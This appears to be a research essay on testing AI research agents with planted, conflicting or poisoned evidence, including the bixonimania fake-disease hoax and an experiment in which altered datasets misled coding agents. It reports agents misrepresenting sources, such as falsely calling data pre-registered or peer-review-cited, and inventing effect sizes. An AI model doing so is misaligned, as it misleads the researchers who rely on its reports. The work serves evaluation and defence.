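Many datasets, including *HealthContradict* (2025), test how models respond when sources conflict. *BioDivergence* (Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026), which takes its conflicts from published abstracts, also examines why two findings differ. In one example, a laboratory threshold for antibiotic resistance works well on bacteria from Greek intensive care units but misclassifies 30% of resistant samples in a Thai study. The right response is to identify the differences in location, bacterial strains and testing method that could make both findings true.

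A model has to place each pair of claims in one of six categories:

- no conflict
- direct contradiction, where the claims are incompatible under the same conditions
- contextual contradiction, where a stated difference in conditions explains the disagreement
- apparent contradiction with too little detail to judge
- evidence too weak to judge
- unresolved scientific controversy

The agent also has to choose the relevant differences from a list of 13, which includes population, location, date, assay, dose, disease subtype, strain and outcome measured. It then identifies the most important one and writes an explanation.

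The researchers started with 202,180 abstracts and used a program to extract claims and find pairs that might conflict. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, labelled many of the pairs, including the whole test set, and simple rules labelled some of the training set. No panel of experts checked the labels.

The available checks suggest that many labels are unreliable. When the researchers ran the same model again on 100 pairs, its labels matched the earlier ones 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.456. Labels from another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, matched the originals on 64% of about 1,000 pairs, with a kappa of 0.20. The researchers gave Llama only the claims, not the abstracts, so some disagreement was likely. But it labelled 66 pairs as direct contradictions, compared with one in the original labels.

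The main test set of 842 pairs contains no direct contradictions, so it doesn't test whether a model can distinguish a real contradiction from a contextual one, which is the skill the benchmark was designed to measure. A model that attributed every conflict to differences in context would not be penalized.

A model that Hossain and colleagues trained for the task chose the right category for 69.3% of the test pairs, and Mistral-7B, without special training, did so for 55.2%. Their F1 scores for contextual contradictions, which combine precision with the share of those contradictions found, were 0.40 and 0.39 out of 1. The trained model had scored 0.52 on an earlier version of the test, but 93.6% of the pairs in that version shared an abstract with the training data. On that version, it correctly named the most important difference 56.1% of the time, while always giving the most common answer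 would have scored 55.2%. The researchers tested only small models, so these results are weak evidence of how well the research agents of late 2026 would do.

Having experts label real conflicts would help, but it wouldn't guarantee one right explanation for each. In *Building an Atlas of Social Experiments* (2026), experts and a language model separately tried to reconcile conflicting studies. They reached the same broad explanation for an average of 8 of 13 conflicts in management and psychology and 9.7 of 12 in education. Where they differed, nobody could say for certain which explanation was right.

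### Simulating a literature from one known effect

An evaluator who creates a conflict between studies knows the reason for it. *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (2026) uses a related method to test analysis code, generating artificial patient data from a known causal model. To test how agents read a literature, the evaluator can generate whole studies from a known effect and have a language model write them up.

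Suppose trehalose raises the survival of dried yeast by 18 percentage points when the yeast is stored at 30°C and makes no difference at 4°C. For study $i$, with $n_i$ batches in each group, the observed difference in survival is

$$y_i = \delta(x_i) + u_i + e_i, \qquad e_i \sim N\!\left(0, \frac{2s^2}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $\delta(x_i)$ is the true effect at storage temperature $x_i$, $u_i$ is the difference between laboratories, $e_i$ is random error, and $s$ is the spread between batches. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume $u_i$ is zero and $s$ is 12 points. The standard error is then 6 points for a study with eight batches per group and 3 points for one with 32.

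The evaluator simulates ten studies and publishes every large study, but publishes small ones only if the result is statistically significant, which requires a difference of at least 11.8 points. One possible set of results is:

| Storage temperature | Batches per group | Difference in survival (points) | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30°C | 8 | +24 | Yes |
| 30°C | 8 | +19 | Yes |
| 30°C | 8 | +11 | No |
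| 30°C | 32 | +17 | Yes |
| 4°C | 8 | +13 | Yes |
| 4°C | 8 | +4 | No |
| 4°C | 8 | +2 | No |
| 4°C | 8 | −5 | No |
| 4°C | 8 | −8 | No |
| 4°C | 32 | −1 | Yes |

The agent sees five papers, four of which report a benefit. An agent that counts papers will conclude that trehalose works. One that expects a single fabricated paper will probably reject the large study at 4°C, which is the best evidence about cold storage. Averaging all five, with more weight on the larger studies, gives a benefit of 10.9 points, which is wrong at both temperatures.

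The better approach is to average the studies at each temperature separately. Each large study gets four times the weight of a small one, because its standard error is half as large:

$$\text{30°C: } \frac{24+19+4\times17}{6} = 18.5, \qquad \text{4°C: } \frac{13+4\times(-1)}{5} = 1.8$$

The 95% confidence intervals run from about 14 to 23 points at 30°C and from −3 to 7 at 4°C. A good agent should report that trehalose substantially improves survival at 30°C, and that the evidence at 4°C suggests little or no benefit but can't rule out a modest one. It should add that the small positive study at 4°C may be a chance result and that unpublished studies could change the estimates, but it has no reason to call any of the papers fabricated.

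The two published studies at 4°C also disagree, and no difference in conditions explains why. If a treatment is useless, there is about a 12% chance that at least one of five small studies will show a significant benefit, and this publication rule ensures that readers see that result. An agent that attributes the conflict to a difference in the yeast or the drying method has invented an explanation.

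Temperature can be the right explanation only if nothing else in the corpus varies with it. If every 30°C study used one yeast strain and every 4°C study used another, the agent couldn't tell which mattered, and the answer key should accept only a report that says the two can't be separated. The evaluator should also vary the order of the papers between runs, because Yang and colleagues found that models favour evidence that appears earlier.

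The evaluator can make the corpus more realistic by adding a registry of all ten planned experiments, which would let an agent discover that five were never published. They can also write two papers about the same batches of yeast to test whether an agent notices that they share data. King warns that a synthesis shouldn't count papers as independent evidence if they analyse the same data.

In some corpora, "both are right, under different conditions" should be the wrong answer, or an agent could pass by writing it every time. In one version, trehalose works equally well at both temperatures, and the studies disagree only by chance. In another, it works only at 30°C, but the corpus includes a large fabricated study showing a benefit at 4°C. The agent would then need to find a fault in that study or report that the conflict at 4°C remains unresolved.

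## Should planted studies stay in a closed corpus?

Instead of building a corpus, an evaluator could publish a false study on the open web and see which AI systems repeat it. The study would have to pass a real website's screening and compete with real papers in search results, which no closed corpus can fully imitate. But people would read it too, and the evaluator couldn't count on removing it from circulation. A Swedish team ran this kind of test in 2024 with an invented eye condition called bixonimania. In July 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published an experiment that kept much of the realism without making false material public.

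### An invented eye condition

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, noticed that few of her students understood where language models get their information. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she wanted an example they could trace from a few web pages to a chatbot's answer. Her team invented a disease in which blue light from screens turns the eyelids pink. In early 2024 they described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review).

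The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), reports that an AI program recognises the condition in photographs with 92% accuracy and that roughly one person in 90,000 has it. The second, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), describes a randomised trial in which four weeks of blue light darkened the skin around people's eyes.

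None of these authors exists, and the lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser". The disease's name is also a clue, because "mania" is a psychiatric term, as Osmanovic Thunström pointed out (reported in La Nación, 2026). In its acknowledgements, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* thanks a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise. It also calls its 92% accuracy impressive because "this entire paper is made up", and the trial recruited "fifty made-up individuals".

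A reader could also reject the trial without getting any of the jokes. It defines blue light as 500–700 nanometres, which is green to red. It sorts skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale from Q to Z, when the real scale runs from I to VI. Before the trial began, the exposed group rated their eyelid pinkness at 7 out of 10 and the control group rated theirs at 4, a surprisingly large difference if a computer assigned people at random.

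However, neither abstract mentions that the study is invented, so an AI system that used only the abstract or a search preview would not have seen the plainest clues.

### What the chatbots answered

*Nature* published an account of the experiment in April 2026. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, *Nature* found that several chatbots were treating the disease as real in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match it. La Nación reports that Perplexity, a search engine that writes answers, repeated the figure of one in 90,000.

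Some of these answers were to questions that mentioned bixonimania by name. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light.

The dates make it hard to tell which of the team's documents the chatbots had used. The blog posts started appearing in March 2024, the first preprint went online on 26 April and the second on 6 May. The April answers could therefore have used the first preprint only if they came in the last five days of the month, and could not have used the second. The figure of one in 90,000 doesn't identify the source either, because one blog post, judging by its title, was about how many people had the disease and may have given the same number.

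Osmanovic Thunström built the experiment around training data, particularly Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive that many developers use to train models. But training and releasing a model usually takes months, so answers that appeared within weeks more likely came from live web searches.

By 2026 the chatbots' answers had become more cautious, but not consistently. Copilot described bixonimania as not yet a widely recognised diagnosis. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that ChatGPT called it "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label" in a March reply to *Nature*, then described it as real a few days later.

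### A citation in a medical journal

The disease had also appeared in the medical literature. For *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in northern India. In one sentence of their discussion, they call bixonimania an emerging form of the condition and cite the second preprint. None of the paper's results depends on that sentence.

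The paper appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, in November 2024. The journal retracted it on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* asked about it. According to the editor's notice, *Retraction* (2026), the editorial staff lost confidence in the work because it contained three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. The researchers disagreed with the decision.

Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more confident that the disease was real. This is plausible, since a peer-reviewed paper had mentioned the disease by name, but the published accounts include no measurements from before and after the paper came out.

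### What a public demonstration can show

One example is enough to prove that a planted study can spread. The preprint server approved a paper openly labeled as made up, chatbots repeated its subject as fact, and three dermatologists cited the follow-up in a journal article that passed peer review. A closed corpus couldn't have revealed most of this, because screeners and busy researchers looking for a reference never see its documents.

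The invented name also makes the information easier to trace. Nobody had written about bixonimania before 2024, so a chatbot that linked it to blue light without a hint from the user had almost certainly picked this up from the team's material, directly or through someone who repeated it. But a chatbot asked directly about bixonimania might instead make up a description, as it might for any medical-sounding name. The team could have checked for this by asking about a second invented disease that they had never posted anywhere.

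The demonstration can't show how often chatbots fail, because one answer doesn't reveal how many others were correct. ChatGPT reversed its answer in March 2026, so a reporter who asked only once could have concluded either that it had recognized the hoax or that it hadn't. The demonstration also can't show what made the false claim persuasive. The format, the repetition across several pages and the lack of any competing account of bixonimania might all have contributed, but nobody varied them separately.

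The bixonimania test also can't be repeated, because many explanations of the hoax have appeared online since *Nature*'s article. A chatbot that now identifies bixonimania as fake may simply be drawing on one of them.

### Altered data in private repositories

In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) ran a controlled test of a related danger, altering datasets instead of writing papers. Research agents can now download and analyse public data themselves, so someone might mislead them just by republishing an altered dataset.

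The researchers chose five subjects: hiring discrimination, immigration and fertility in Europe, police traffic stops in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of generative AI on people's motivation. For each, they made two altered versions of real data, with misleading documentation. One version contradicted a finding that the original data supported, and the other exaggerated it.

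The researchers stored the altered data in private repositories on four ordinary data-sharing sites, including GitHub and Kaggle. The agents searched these sites through a tool that used the team's credentials, so private and public datasets appeared together in the results. The tool also changed the label that marked a repository as private. According to the logs, no agent noticed. One researcher altered the data while another independently wrote the research questions, none of which mentioned a dataset.

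The team tested Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each agent worked five times on every combination of subject, altered version and three ways of asking the question, for a total of 450 runs.

The agents retrieved the altered data in 84.2% of runs and ended with a false result and no caveat in 49.6%. The latter rate was 62.0% for Gemini, 55.3% for Claude and 31.3% for Codex. Agents flagged a problem with the data in only 27 runs (6.0%), and in 23 of those they blamed an honest error. That explanation is arguably good enough, since an agent can leave out wrong numbers without knowing why they are wrong.

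All 450 runs included altered data, so there was no clean condition for comparison. Altering the data in opposite directions partly makes up for this. Including runs with caveats, the data misled agents in 60.4% of runs when it contradicted the original finding and in 58.2% when it exaggerated it. If the agents had only been repeating what they already believed, one direction should have misled them much more often than the other.

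The wording of the question mattered too. Agents reached the false conclusion in 61.3% of runs after a one-sentence request and in 26.7% after a long request for critical analysis. Retrieval of the data fell only from 90.7% to 76.7%, while the share of false conclusions among runs that retrieved it fell from about 68% to 35%. Most of the improvement therefore came after retrieval, although Gyevnár and colleagues attribute much of it to agents not retrieving the data. The rate of flagging hardly changed, at 3.3% and 6.0%. Agents often seem to have set the data aside as unsuitable for the question without realising that anyone had altered it.

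The logs also recorded mistakes that an outside observer of a commercial chatbot could not have seen. One agent claimed that an altered dataset came from a pre-registered study. Another claimed that a peer-reviewed paper cited the altered data, when the paper cited only the original. Some agents criticised the original data but trusted the altered version, even though its documentation contained the same criticisms.

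### The provenance audit

In a second set of 450 runs, the researchers tested two defences. In the first, they instructed the agent to behave like a rigorous, critical scientist. In the second, they also told it to audit each dataset's provenance (its origin and history). The agent had to look for credible papers that used the dataset, examine its downloads and other signs of use, check the numbers for anomalies, compare them with related datasets, and consider whether someone had manipulated them.

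| Condition (150 runs each) | Used the altered data | False results, manipulation not fully recognised | Flagged a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence request | 86.0% | 77.3% | 8.0% |
| Scientist instruction | 80.7% | 55.3% | 30.7% |
| Scientist instruction and audit | 40.0% | 8.7% | 77.3% |

With the audit, none of the 150 runs ended in a false result without a caveat, compared with 16.7% of runs with the instruction alone. The true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, and the runs used only ten altered datasets, so the audit might do worse on new ones.

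Containment may also have made the audit look more effective than it is. A dataset in a private repository can't attract citations or outside users, and their absence was an easy clue for two of the five checks. Gyevnár and colleagues point out that an attacker could inflate the signs of use on a public site. Reassuringly, the checks most strongly associated with a high-risk verdict were the comparison with related datasets and the search for anomalies, neither of which depends on whether a repository is private.

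The audit told agents to suspect manipulation, which could have led them to reject everything. Gyevnár and colleagues report that it resulted in advice against using genuine data in three cases, a false positive rate of 2.0%, and all three datasets contained real anomalies. This is a small drawback for a defence that raised flagging from 8.0% to 77.3%.

The 84.2% retrieval rate is probably the figure least likely to hold on the open web, because the agents were told to try the team's search tool before searching more widely. In spot checks without that instruction, they still looked for datasets, but this doesn't show that they would have found the altered ones among everything else online. The experiment also can't show whether a data-sharing site would have removed the datasets, or whether a scientist reading the agent's report would have believed it.

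### Who bears the cost of a public test

Anyone the bixonimania preprints misled was taking part in the experiment without knowing it. The first preprint states that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis and that most patients recover after wearing blue-light-filtering glasses for two weeks. Someone with a real eye infection could have read this in a chatbot's answer, bought the glasses and put off seeing a doctor. No published account reports such a case, but the team could not find out who had asked chatbots about the condition.

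Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the team consulted physicians, patients and others to make the experiment as harmless as possible. A false study about pink eyelids was fairly safe, but one about drug doses or a dangerous pathogen could do far more damage. Still, advisers can't consent for everyone who might ask a chatbot a question.

University of Zurich researchers faced the same objection after using AI in Reddit discussions without the users' consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst argues that study participants provide a service, so researchers must inform them of the risks, even low ones. This is hard with a false study, because telling readers that the disease is invented ends the test. Researchers sometimes explain the deception to participants afterwards, but to do that they have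 to know who the participants were.

Banchhor and her colleagues were also harmed. They were responsible for citing a preprint that they hadn't read, or hadn't read closely. But the journal retracted their study of 250 real patients over references unrelated to its measurements, and one of those references existed only because of the experiment. The journal may have had good reason to distrust the rest of the paper. Even so, an evaluator who publishes a false study should expect some researchers to cite it and be harmed as a result.

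### Taking a false study back

The preprint server withdrew the trial on 10 April 2026, 23 months after posting it and three days after *Nature*'s article. The page is now titled *Withdrawn* and carries a statement that the content was fabricated. This warns people who visit the page, but the statement doesn't appear on earlier copies. The team had released the preprints under a licence that lets anyone redistribute them, and web archives may keep the original text indefinitely. A developer who trains a model on an old web crawl could therefore include the disease in the training data without the withdrawal notice.

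An evaluator who does publish a false study should set a withdrawal date in advance, keep a list of every place the study appears, and search regularly for citations. They should write to researchers who cite it before a journal has to act. The team could have written to Banchhor and colleagues in November 2024, 16 months before the retraction.

Sometimes the evaluator can stop before publication. The preprint server received the first paper on 15 April 2024, approved it on 25 April and put it online the next day. The team knew by 25 April that the paper had passed screening. If they had been testing only the server, they could have withdrawn the paper then, before any patient or chatbot saw it. Such a test would deceive only the screening staff if the server's managers agreed to it.

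### Keeping a closed corpus closed

A closed corpus can leak if someone uploads the files by mistake or an agent with internet access copies a passage to a public page. The agents in Gyevnár and colleagues' experiment had unrestricted internet access, so private storage didn't remove this risk entirely. An evaluator can reduce the risk by letting agents read from the web but not post to it, and by checking whether the model's provider is allowed to train on the text the model processes.

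The corpus should also do as little harm as possible if it leaks. An altered copy of a published paper shouldn't keep its authors' names, because a leak would make them appear to have reported something they never found. Invented names should be checked to make sure they don't match real people or include the names of real institutions. Zhu and colleagues' "MIT Quantum Simulation Center" doesn't exist, but a leaked document would attach MIT's name to a false claim.

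Each stored file can carry a warning in its title, abstract and page headers, plus a unique string that lets developers filter it out of training data. The testing software removes these marks before the agent reads the document. The abstract needs a warning because people who read only the abstracts of the bixonimania preprints missed the admissions in the body that the work was made up.

Secrecy makes a result harder to check. Gyevnár and colleagues published their experimental code, research questions and audit instructions, but put the altered datasets, the code that made them and the detailed results behind a password that the first author gives out on request. Another team can try the audit on its own data but needs the password to repeat the original experiment. Shah and Ozgur also withheld the full corpus of their invented worlds.

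Leaving the password with one person is risky, because that person may change jobs or refuse a critic access. A university archive or an independent institute could instead hold the files and grant access under published rules. Alternatively, the evaluator can run other teams' agents on the corpus and return only the scores. This protects the documents better but makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the answer key, so at least a few reviewers should see the full corpus. The evaluator can also publish a digital fingerprint of the corpus before testing begins, so that those reviewers can confirm that nobody has changed the documents since.

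## Does performance on planted conflicts predict judgment on real literature?

A good score in a closed corpus matters only if the agent also judges real papers well. Transfer is the extent to which performance on planted conflicts predicts performance on real literature. With full transfer, agents would rank similarly on both kinds of material, make errors at similar rates and make them for the same reasons.

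A planted test can correctly predict how agents rank, how often they fail or why they fail without predicting the other two. Suppose three agents adopt planted false conclusions in 10%, 20% and 30% of their reports. If they adopt false conclusions from real papers in 40%, 50% and 60% of reports, the test ranks them correctly, but the first agent's real rate is four times its test rate. If the real rates are instead 30%, 20% and 10%, the test gets the average right but reverses the ranking. Even if every rate matches, the agents might fail the planted test because they stop searching too early and fail on real papers because they misread statistics. Training them to search longer would then improve their test scores but not their performance on real papers.

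Evaluators who plant errors in papers often leave open whether performance on those errors predicts judgment on real literature. Litvak states that nobody knows how the 100 planted errors compare with the errors in real papers, and Zubeldia and colleagues admit something similar about their error types. Xi and colleagues aimed their errors at each paper's key claims, but real mistakes can occur anywhere in a paper.

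### Conflicting health advice

One comparison predates research agents. Gatto, Basak and Preum (2022), in *Scope of Pre-trained Language Models for Detecting Conflicting Health Information*, trained small language models to recognise and classify conflicts between pieces of health advice. Their data included 2,006 real pairs from health websites and apps, and 1,897 synthetic pairs. For each synthetic pair, a crowd worker received a real piece of advice, such as "Drink less alcohol", and wrote a conflicting one, such as "Drink less alcohol if you suffer from heart disease".

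The scores below are F1 scores. The last column gives the Spearman correlation between how eight methods, including random guessing, rank on the two test sets, calculated from their published scores. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.

| Type of conflict | Best overall model (DeBERTa-v3), real pairs | Same model, synthetic pairs | Rank correlation, eight methods |
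|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (opposite advice) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Sub-typical (milk or full-fat milk) | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Conditional (only for some people) | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Temporal (only at some times) | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Error rates on the synthetic pairs didn't transfer to real ones, because the synthetic pairs were easier for this model in every category. The rankings of methods transferred to some extent, but eight methods are too few to say how well. The observed correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9.

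The models also seem to have failed for different reasons. Crowd workers could create a conditional conflict by adding a clause with "if", which gave the models a shortcut. In real advice, the condition can be less obvious, as in "Don't exercise on an empty stomach", and the conditional classifier had trouble with examples like this. Synthetic direct conflicts were also shorter, averaging 55 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 86 for real ones.

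Adding the synthetic pairs to the real training data raised DeBERTa-v3's score on real direct conflicts from 0.67 to 0.75, but lowered the scores of two older models, BERT (from 0.49 to 0.38) and RoBERTa (from 0.62 to 0.51). For sub-typical conflicts, all three models scored higher after training on synthetic pairs alone than on real pairs alone. Training on synthetic conflicts can therefore help a model with real ones, even when its performance on synthetic conflicts is a poor guide to how often it will fail on real ones.

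### Twenty-seven natural conflicts

A newer comparison, *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), claims that synthetic and natural conflicts are equally difficult. It tested 13 language models on questions and documents based on the operating logs of Chinese businesses in fields such as energy, law and finance. The logs contained only 27 natural conflicts between documents, so the team used a language model to create 282 more by changing numbers, dates, names and other facts.

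On average, the models recognised 36.0% of the natural conflicts and 32.2% of the synthetic ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.12), and its confidence interval lay within the researchers' chosen equivalence margin of ±20 percentage points.

That margin is wide. The best of the 13 models, DeepSeek-R1, recognised 44.3% of all the conflicts and the worst, GPT-4.1, recognised 18.5%, a gap of 25.8 points. With a 20-point margin, a difference almost as large as that gap would count as no difference.

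Twenty-seven conflicts are also too few. For a single model with these average scores, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{27} + \frac{0.322 \times 0.678}{282}} \approx 0.097$$

The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 15 points in one direction to 23 in the other, which is wider than the margin. Averaging over models helps less than one might expect, because they all faced the same 27 conflicts. If those were unusually easy, they were probably easy for most of the models. The researchers' test treats the models as the sample, so it supports a conclusion about other models facing these 27 conflicts, not about other natural conflicts. Estimating one model's recognition rate to within five points would take about 350 natural conflicts.

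The team did find a difference in how well the documents supported the models' answers. They supported 82.7% of the statements in answers about natural conflicts, but only 68.4% in answers about synthetic ones (p < 0.001). The study therefore gives weak evidence that models notice the two kinds of conflict about equally often, and some evidence that they handle them differently. None of this evidence concerns scientific papers, and the models date from 2025.

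### Planted contradictions and withdrawn papers

Teo, Yamada and colleagues made the closest comparison in science so far in *Beyond Imitation* (October 2026). They ran the same four AI reviewing systems on papers with planted contradictions and on papers whose authors had withdrawn them because of an error.

The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro map the claims, evidence and methods in 257 AI conference papers. It then planted 1,164 contradictions by altering passages at different distances from each paper's main claims. The systems found fewer contradictions as the distance grew, so the map was a reasonable guide to how noticeable an error would be.

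The team's own system, Multi-Layered Review, ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and found more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a main claim. That figure counts an error as found if any of four reviews mentioned it. All four systems did worse on the withdrawn papers:

| System | Raised a problem similar to the author's | Raised exactly the author's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Layered Review | 26.1% | 16.1% |
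| AgentReview | 18.5% | 5.7% |
| AI Reviewer | 13.7% | 9.0% |
| LLM-Review | 5.2% | 2.4% |

The same system came first on both kinds of error, which is mildly encouraging, but with four systems this would happen a quarter of the time by chance. The second and third places also depend on how strictly the judge matches a review to the author's explanation. In one case, the author withdrew a paper because of a flaw in Lemma 9, and the review described Lemmas 7 and 9 as not convincingly established, which counted as a miss under the strict rule.

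The difference between planted and real errors can't explain all of the fall from 70% to 26%. The systems were designed to review AI papers, which is where the errors were planted, but the withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics. The planted errors may also have been easier to spot because some didn't fit the surrounding sentences, a problem that people found in 34% of the 50 they checked. Finding a contradiction between two passages is also a different task from finding the step where a proof fails.

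### Errors that authors admitted

The withdrawn papers came from a collection that Zhang and Abernethy (2025) built for *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*. They started with 6,018 papers withdrawn for apparently critical errors and kept 1,225 whose authors had explained the error clearly. They tested five models on 245 of these, asking each to list up to five critical problems without searching the web.

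OpenAI's o3 did best, finding the author's error in 48.2% of papers given as PDFs and 50.6% given as source text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in 11.0% of papers as PDFs and 24.1% as source text, so its PDF score partly reflects trouble with the format. These models were current in mid-2025 and are now old.

The o3 score is much higher than any that Teo and colleagues reported on papers from the same collection. The models, the requests and some details of the scoring differed. A model asked to list critical errors may find more of them than one asked to write a general review.

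Deciding whether a model has found the right error is difficult. Zhang and Abernethy used Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 as judges and required both to agree. o3's own score would have been 80.4% with Gemini as the only judge and 50.2% with o3 as the only judge. Gemini sometimes guessed that a complaint about an unnumbered equation referred to the equation in the author's comment. A planted error is easier to score because the evaluator knows exactly which passage changed.

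An author's admission is strong evidence that an error exists, but it covers only the error the author noticed, so a model gets no credit for finding a different real mistake. The judges separately assessed all of o3's complaints without an answer key and accepted only 29.5%. Zhang and Abernethy also excluded errors that a reader couldn't detect from the manuscript, such as bugs in code, unreliable raw data and mistakes in a paper on which the work relied. That was fair to the models, but a research agent has to cope with such errors by comparing studies, and this test includes no other studies to compare.

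### Retracted papers

Retractions are easier to look up than errors, but they are a less reliable sign that a finding is false. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models about 161 retracted articles that had received a lot of public attention. The models worked offline from each article's title and abstract. All the articles were retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

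GPT OSS 120B labeled 82% of the articles as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B labeled 84% that way, and DeepSeek R1 70B 88%. Even when the models identified a retraction, they usually gave the wrong reason. For example, Gemma attributed the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, while the journal's notice described problems with the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

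False alarms seem to have been extremely rare. Thelwall gave the three models the full text of 34,070 articles that journals hadn't retracted. Together, the models wrongly called an article retracted 55 times and correctly answered "not retracted" 48,977 times, an error rate of 0.11%. That rate excludes another 46,968 responses that were missing or in the wrong format.

This result is weak evidence about the models' judgment, because they appeared very uncritical when asked about retraction but very critical when asked about errors. When Thelwall asked the same models whether the articles contained clear errors in their methods, Gemma reported them in 97–100% of the articles it assessed in each journal, and GPT OSS in 58–95%. Thelwall checked some of these claims by hand, covering 30 articles, and found only two that seemed plausible.

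Thelwall's answer key therefore measures whether a model remembers that a paper was retracted. A research agent with web access could pass by looking up the retraction, without using any scientific judgment. An agent that correctly distrusted a flawed paper would fail if it didn't know about the retraction. A model also gets no credit for doubting a bad paper that hasn't been retracted.

### Web pages that disagree

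*HealthContradict* pairs each health question with two real web pages, one supporting the right answer and one the wrong answer. Specialists who prepared the questions for a search-engine competition supplied the right answers and cited scientific evidence for each.

The dataset has 920 pairs of pages but only 81 questions, so it contains much less independent information than its size suggests. The correct answer is "no" in 73.5% of pairs, so a model that always answered "no" would beat several of the small models tested.

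The pages are labelled by the answer they support, regardless of the reasons they give. When the question is whether coffee can help people lose weight, the "correct" page promotes green coffee, and the "incorrect" page denies that coffee can magically cause weight loss. An agent could sensibly distrust the page promoting green coffee and still lose marks. Scoring against these labels measures whether a model reaches the accepted answer despite conflicting sources, but not whether it has chosen the better source.

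*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) used the dataset to test six open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The models averaged 82.5% accuracy when the correct page came first and 71.4% when the incorrect one did. Reversing the order changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. The models had both pages each time, so the order couldn't have affected what they retrieved.

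Xiao and Yu found a different result with invented documents. When they gave models all the relevant documents at once, order made no detectable difference to nine out of ten models. Their models were larger, and their documents were only a sentence or two long, while the real pages average 2,347 words. Either difference could explain the contrast. An evaluator who tested only short invented documents might conclude that order stops mattering once an agent has all the evidence, which may not be true for full papers.

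Order effects can also depend on small details of the test. Meditron3-8B, a medical model, scored almost the same in either order in the original study (79.6% with the correct page first and 79.8% with it second), but order made a seven-point difference in the follow-up. The prompt format or the sample of questions may be responsible. If one model's result can change this much on the same dataset, researchers should repeat a comparison of planted and real material several times before attributing any difference to the material.

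Han and colleagues also found that when models saw only the incorrect page, their accuracy fell to 42.5% and they were no longer more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

### Conclusions from medical reviews

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduced SciConBench, the test most like a research agent's normal work. Each question comes from a Cochrane review. The agent searches the web, weighs the studies and writes a conclusion, which the evaluators compare with the reviewers' own.

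An agent that can search the web may find the review. Jung and colleagues therefore built a "clean room" that blocks Cochrane's websites, pages that mention Cochrane or the review's title, and search results published after the review. One agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still fetched a review from a medical database by using its DOI from memory, so the researchers blocked that method too.

The scoring system splits each conclusion into separate facts. Precision is $s(1-c)$, where $s$ is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports and $c$ is the share it contradicts. Recall is the share of the reviewers' facts that the agent's conclusion includes, and F1 combines the two. On 268 reviews published after the models' training ended, OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored 0.508 with open access and 0.337 in the clean room, the best clean-room score in the main experiment. By September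 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol had reached 0.411 on a newer set of 185 reviews, while six other recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.299 and 0.324.

Leaks also changed how the systems ranked. Perplexity's sonar-reasoning-pro beat GPT-5.1 by 0.392 to 0.344 with open access, but lost by 0.220 to 0.300 in the clean room. A transfer study that let agents find the reviews would partly compare their skill at judging planted evidence with their skill at looking up the answers.

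Of the facts o3-deep-research gave in the clean room, the reviews supported 45.0%, contradicted 6.3%, and neither supported nor contradicted 48.7%. Some of that last group may be true, so the agent's F1 of 0.337 doesn't mean that two-thirds of its statements were false. Still, 73.1% of its conclusions contained at least one contradicted fact.

The highest realistic score is also unclear. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 when Jung and colleagues submitted them as answers, which shows only that the scoring system gives a high score to a perfect match. A second team of experts might emphasise different findings and score much lower. Two doctors who labelled a sample of facts for precision agreed on only 69% of them. The score measures agreement with a careful expert summary, which may be incomplete or mistaken.

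The failures differed from those in *DRNOISE*, where most of GPT-5.4's errors began with an incomplete search. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs and found synthesis mistakes in 18 and mistakes in finding or choosing sources in six. For example, agents exaggerated the certainty of weak evidence or invented effect sizes. The two studies used different models and tasks, and 20 logs is a small sample. Still, telling an agent to keep searching, which could help in *DRNOISE*, would do little for one that overstates what it has already found.

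### The missing study

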